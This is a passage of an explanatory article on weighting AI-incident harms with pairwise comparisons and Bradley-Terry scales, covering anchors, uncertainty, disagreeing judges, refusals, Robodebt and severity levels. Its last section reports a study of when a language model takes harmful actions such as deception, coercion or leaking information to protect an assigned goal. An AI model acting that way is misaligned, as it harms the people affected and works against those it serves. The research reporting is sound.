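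A scale for 200 incidents would have 19,900 possible pairs, so the regulator would have to choose which ones to compare. Jayasinghe and colleagues cite an analysis of 101 education datasets, which suggested that about ten comparisons per item are generally enough for a reliable scale. Ten is far too few for severity weights, though it may be enough for ranking essays. Even if a card is compared with ten evenly matched cards whose scores are known exactly, its score has a standard error of about 0.63. Each extra point of score multiplies the weight by ten in this example, so the 95% interval would run from one-seventeenth of the estimated weight to 17 times the estimate.

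The choice of pairs matters as well as their number. If judges compared injuries only with injuries and privacy breaches only with privacy breaches, their votes could not place one group relative to the other. One pair linking the groups would solve this in principle, but every comparison between them would then depend on that pair. Suppose 30 judges vote on it and split 20 to 10. The gap is 0.69, with a standard error of 0.39, so all the privacy weights could be too high or too low together by a factor of nearly six. It is much safer to compare each card with several cards from other categories, and to choose pairs close enough for people to disagree.

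### From votes to weights

The regulator fits a Bradley-Terry model to the votes. When every pair gets the same number of votes, as here, the fit depends only on how often judges called each card worse. For example, judges called the fatal collision worse in 495 of its 700 comparisons. The computer finds the scores that predict exactly 495 for this card and the observed total for every other card, then sets the average score to zero.

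Next come the reference cases. The crushed hand has a score of −1.5 and a weight of 0.1, and the hearing loss has a score of 0.5 and a weight of 10. The logarithms of these weights, −1 and 1, differ by 2, and so do the scores. The line through the two cases is therefore:

log₁₀ weight = 0.5 + score

The nuclear analysts used this same log-linear form for error probabilities. The fatal collision's score of 1.0 gives 10^1.5, or about 32.

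| Card | Times judged worse, out of 700 | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| False debt (one person) | 85 | −2.0 | 0.032 |
| Crushed hand | 136 | −1.5 | 0.1 (fixed) |
| Fake pictures | 295 | −0.3 | 1.6 |
| Pension loss | 372 | 0.2 | 5.0 |
| Hearing loss | 419 | 0.5 | 10 (fixed) |
| Leaked records | 435 | 0.6 | 13 |
| Fatal collision | 495 | 1.0 | 32 |
| Eye surgery | 563 | 1.5 | 100 (known: 1,000) |

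An error of only 0.3 in a score doubles or halves the weight. If the votes are independent and the reference weights are exact, the 95% interval for the fatal collision runs from about 17 to 58. But the votes are not quite independent, because each judge casts 28 of them. The regulator should therefore estimate the interval by resampling whole judges. This means drawing 100 judges at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, then refitting the scores and the line, and repeating the process about a thousand times.

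Each round should also draw new values for the reference weights. The weight for hearing loss is very uncertain. WHO's prediction of 0.281 would put the hearing loss case at 13 instead of 10, and the fatal collision at 44 instead of 32. An error in the weight for the crushed hand would hardly affect the fatal collision but would strongly affect the false debt at the other end of the scale.

### A held-out reference case that misses by a factor of ten

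The line predicts a weight of 100 for the eye surgery, but its known weight is 1,000. Sampling error would put the prediction between about 50 and 200, so sampling error alone doesn't explain the difference.

Bending the line above the hearing loss so that it passes through the eye surgery would correct the surgery's weight but make the fatal collision's less accurate. The weight would rise a hundredfold between scores of 0.5 and 1.5, and the collision, halfway between them, would weigh 100. A death at age 40 is only 44 DALYs, and even a newborn's death is only 86. The original line gives the collision a weight of 32, which is much closer to 44.

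The judges may instead have pictured a milder condition than the card was meant to describe. Mildly impaired distance vision has a disability weight of 0.003, about a tenth of the weight for the moderate form. If they had the mild form in mind, the right weight for 800 patients would be 96, almost exactly what the line predicts.

Or they may have understood the condition but not taken in the number of patients, as may have happened with the bombings in the American crime survey.

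A new card describing a single patient can distinguish between these two explanations. One moderate case weighs 1.24, which corresponds to a score of about −0.4 on the original line, and one mild case weighs 0.12, which corresponds to −1.4. If the new card scores −0.4 when the judges compare it with the others, they understood the condition and the line works for one patient. The error then came from treating 800 patients as only about 80 times as bad as one.

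If the new card had fitted neither explanation, the regulator would have had no good reason to trust the line at the top. The regulator could have published weights only up to the hearing loss, or given a tenfold range for anything above it.

The eye surgery case can no longer serve as a test once the regulator has used it to change the method. A second round needs a new held-out case, preferably another with many victims.

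### One victim at a time

In the second round, the regulator replaces each card with many victims with a card for one typical victim, then multiplies the resulting weight by the number of victims. These new cards describe much milder harms, so the regulator adds a milder reference case, a crushed hand that heals in four weeks, which has a known weight of 0.01. Suppose it scores −2.5, exactly as the line predicts. The regulator pairs the mildest cards only with one another, with the false debt and with the less serious injuries, because nobody would call a leaked record worse than a death.

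| Incident | Weight from the whole-event card | Weight for one victim | Victims | New total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pension loss | 5.0 | 0.0032 | 60,000 | 190 |
| Leaked records | 13 | 0.016 | 40,000 | 630 |
| Eye surgery | 100 | 1.26 | 800 | 1,000 |

The pension loss now weighs 190, much closer to the 132 derived from the official value for preventing a death. The four incidents in the opening example (the crushed hand, the leak, the pension loss and the fake pictures) together weigh about 820 instead of 19. Multiplying by the number of victims therefore affects the regulator's quarterly total far more than any sampling error does.

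It is also a moral decision, because some people think that no number of slightly blurred eyes is as bad as a death. Some of the 38% of judges who called the fatal collision worse than the eye surgery may have been expressing that view. If so, the regulator has overruled their moral view rather than corrected a mistake.

The practical reason to multiply by the number of patients is that totals otherwise depend on how a database divides harm into incidents. If harm to 800 patients counts as only 80 times the harm to one, a database that records the surgeries as 800 separate incidents will show ten times as much harm as one that records them as a single event.

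Editors of incident databases face this choice. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, discuss the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. An editor can record the scandal as one incident or as a separate incident for each family, and it is unclear when the harm began or ended.

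Multiplying also magnifies errors. If the score for one leaked record is off by up to 0.3, the total for the leak could be anywhere from about 320 to 1,260. "One typical victim" is a simplification, since some patients' records are far more sensitive than others. Separate cards for ordinary and sensitive records would help.

Some harms have no typical victim. Paeth and colleagues describe harms spread over thousands of people that may be impossible to observe in any one of them, such as those caused by a recommendation algorithm that reinforces existing inequalities. The regulator would have to leave these harms off the scale or judge them as whole events, with all the problems seen with the eye surgery.

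### When groups of judges disagree

The weight of 1.6 for the fake pictures could hide a large disagreement. Suppose half the judges are engineers and half are teachers, and the regulator fits each group's votes separately:

| Group | Crushed hand | Hearing loss | Fake pictures | Weight of the pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers | −1.7 | 0.6 | −0.9 | 0.5 |
| Teachers | −1.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 7.6 |

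Each group needs its own line because the engineers' scores are more spread out, which could simply mean that they agree more with one another. After the conversion, the teachers rate the pictures about 15 times as bad as the engineers do, relative to the same two injuries.

More votes would make the average more precise but would not resolve the disagreement between the two groups, and the average would still shift if the regulator recruited more teachers. The regulator could publish 1.6 with the range from 0.5 to 7.6, or decide whose judgment should count and state that choice. As with the Japanese disability weights, a high correlation between the two groups' scores would not justify ignoring the gap.

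### Judges who refuse to compare

Some judges may refuse to say whether a violation of someone's dignity is worse than an injury. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, cite earlier psychological research on "protected values", which people decline to weigh against other goods. For example, someone may refuse to trade a human life for any amount of money.

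Forcing these judges to choose would produce votes that mean little, so the cards need a "cannot compare" option. The analyst then has to decide what to do with the refusals. Suppose 54 of the 100 judges call the fake pictures worse than the crushed hand, 16 call the hand worse and 30 refuse. On this pair alone, the weight of the pictures would be:

| Treatment of the 30 refusals | Share calling the pictures worse | Weight of the pictures |
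|---|---|---|
| Count them all for the hand | 54% | 0.14 |
| Split them evenly | 69% | 0.63 |
| Leave them out | 77% | 1.6 |
| Count them all for the pictures | 84% | 4.6 |

Leaving refusals out is the usual choice, but it assumes that people who refused would have voted like everyone else. Splitting refusals evenly treats each one as a tie, but someone who finds two harms incomparable may not consider them equal. The regulator should at least publish the number of refusals and the range of weights.

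If refusals are common on pairs that cross categories but rare on pairs within a category, a single scale may not be appropriate. The regulator could then keep a separate scale for rights violations and let politicians decide how to weigh them against injuries, but it could no longer give one total for the quarter.

### Several harms in one event

Robodebt caused other harms besides false debts. The royal commission found that the programme pushed vulnerable people further into debt and caused multiple suicides (RNZ, 2025). The commission's final report linked the programme to at least three suicides, according to The Daily Aus' *Govt makes $475 million settlement for Robodebt victims*.

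When harms fall on different people, the regulator can add the weights. The false debts have a weight of 0.032 for each of 433,000 people, or about 13,700 in total. The three deaths by suicide, at 32 each, add 96. They make up less than 1% of the total, which many people will find hard to accept. This result comes from adding up many small harms, and the weight for a false debt is uncertain because it lies below the original pair of reference cases. But even if that weight were ten times too high, the deaths would still account for only about 7% of the total. Publishing separate figures for the deaths and the debts alongside the total would keep the deaths visible.

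The regulator should not add compensation as a further harm. RNZ reports that the government's repayments and compensation total A$2.4 billion, which has gone or will go to the victims. These payments move part of the loss to taxpayers, so adding them to the original loss would count the same money twice.

Harms to the same person need more care, because they may overlap or make each other worse. The formula for combining disability weights works only for weights between 0 and 1, so the regulator can test for these effects with a card that combines the harms. Suppose the fake pictures weigh 1.6 and losing a teaching job weighs 2. If the harms simply add up, a card on which the teacher loses the job because of the pictures should weigh 3.6 and score about 0.06. If it scores 0.3 instead, its weight is 6.3. The two harms together are then much worse than their sum, and the regulator should use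 the combined card's weight.

### Setting the levels last

Many users will still want levels, which are easier to remember than weights. The regulator can now cut the scale wherever it likes, for example at every power of ten from 1 to 1,000:

| Level | Weight | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 1 | Crushed hand |
| 2 | 1 to 10 | Fake pictures |
| 3 | 10 to 100 | Fatal collision |
| 4 | 100 to 1,000 | Pension loss, leaked records |
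| 5 | Over 1,000 | Robodebt |

On Saeri and colleagues' published scale, the fatal collision, the pension loss and the leaked records would all be at level 3. In this example, the same boundaries apply to every kind of harm because they divide a single scale. The boundaries were chosen for convenience, like those the CVSS designers marked on their ranked list, and moving them would not change any weight.

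An incident near a boundary needs a more cautious label. The leaked records have a weight of 630, but the uncertainty range extends past the boundary at 1,000, so the regulator should report "level 4, possibly 5". Totals and averages should always use the weights, because averaging the levels would reintroduce the errors of the risk matrix.

### Using a language model as the judge

A language model could compare the cards far more quickly and cheaply than 100 people. Jaipersaud and Creager built a scale of harms this way from the answers of one model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They wanted to predict when the model would take a harmful action to protect a goal it had been given.

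Their list had 22 items. Eighteen were harmful actions in six categories, such as deception, coercion and leaking information, with three degrees of severity in each. The other four were outcomes added for reference:

- someone waits ten more minutes for a non-urgent online service
- someone loses a month's income
- someone suffers a life-threatening injury
- one hundred people die

The model compared all 231 pairs. Each pair appeared in ten versions, made from five wordings of the question and both orders of the answers. For each pair, Jaipersaud and Creager took the probabilities that the model assigned to the two possible answers and averaged them over the ten versions, rather than counting votes. They then fitted a Bradley-Terry model.

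The resulting scale's order matched the direction of 98% of the comparisons, and it correctly predicted 96% of comparisons left out of the fit. Dropping any one wording or reversing the order of the answers barely changed the ranking. The scale served its purpose fairly well. Together with a similar scale for the importance of goals, it explained 56% of the variation in how strongly the model favoured harm over refusal in conflicts left out of the fit.

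The scale still does not measure how bad the harms are. No people took part in the comparisons, so the scores describe only this model's preferences, and Jaipersaud and Creager limit their findings to that model. The four reference outcomes help readers see where a threat or a leak falls between a short wait and a hundred deaths, but they have no fixed weights. Zero is the average of all the scores, so ratios between scores have no meaning.

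These distances reflect how confident one model is, whereas those in a human survey reflect how much people disagree. The model's confidence depends partly on a software setting called temperature. Jaipersaud and Creager used a temperature of 1 for these comparisons. At 0.7, which they used elsewhere in the study, the log-odds in each version of a question would be 43% larger. Anchoring would cancel a uniform stretch like this, but the distances would still reflect only one model's judgments.

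The wording of the questions is another obstacle to using the scale for incidents. Most versions asked which action would be worse, or more harmful, to perform. An action can be very wrong and do little damage, as when someone makes a threat and never carries it out. The model also had to answer with a single letter, so it could not refuse to compare. Jaipersaud and Creager looked for protected values by testing whether the model avoided whole categories of harm more than the severity scores predicted. They found little sign of this, but the test did not measure how many people would refuse to compare.

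A model's judgments can be consistent and still match reality only moderately. In *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction*, Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026) had models compare the difficulty of medical exam questions, whose actual difficulty was measured from real candidates' answers. Pairwise comparisons worked better than direct ratings. But even the best predictions, which combined the comparisons with other information, had correlations with measured difficulty of only 0.447 and 0.494 on the two exams. Direct ratings from Claude Opus 5, a much stronger model, did about as well as those predictions.

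Models might judge harm better or worse than they judge exam difficulty. Candidates' results show how hard an exam question is, but the regulator can check a model's severity judgments for something like the fake pictures only against what people think. The regulator could sensibly use a model to find pairs that are likely to be close, so that human judges can concentrate on those, and to spot cards whose meaning changes with small changes in wording. Before using the model's votes in place of human ones, the regulator would have to collect enough human votes to show that the two produce similar weights, including on pairs that cross categories.
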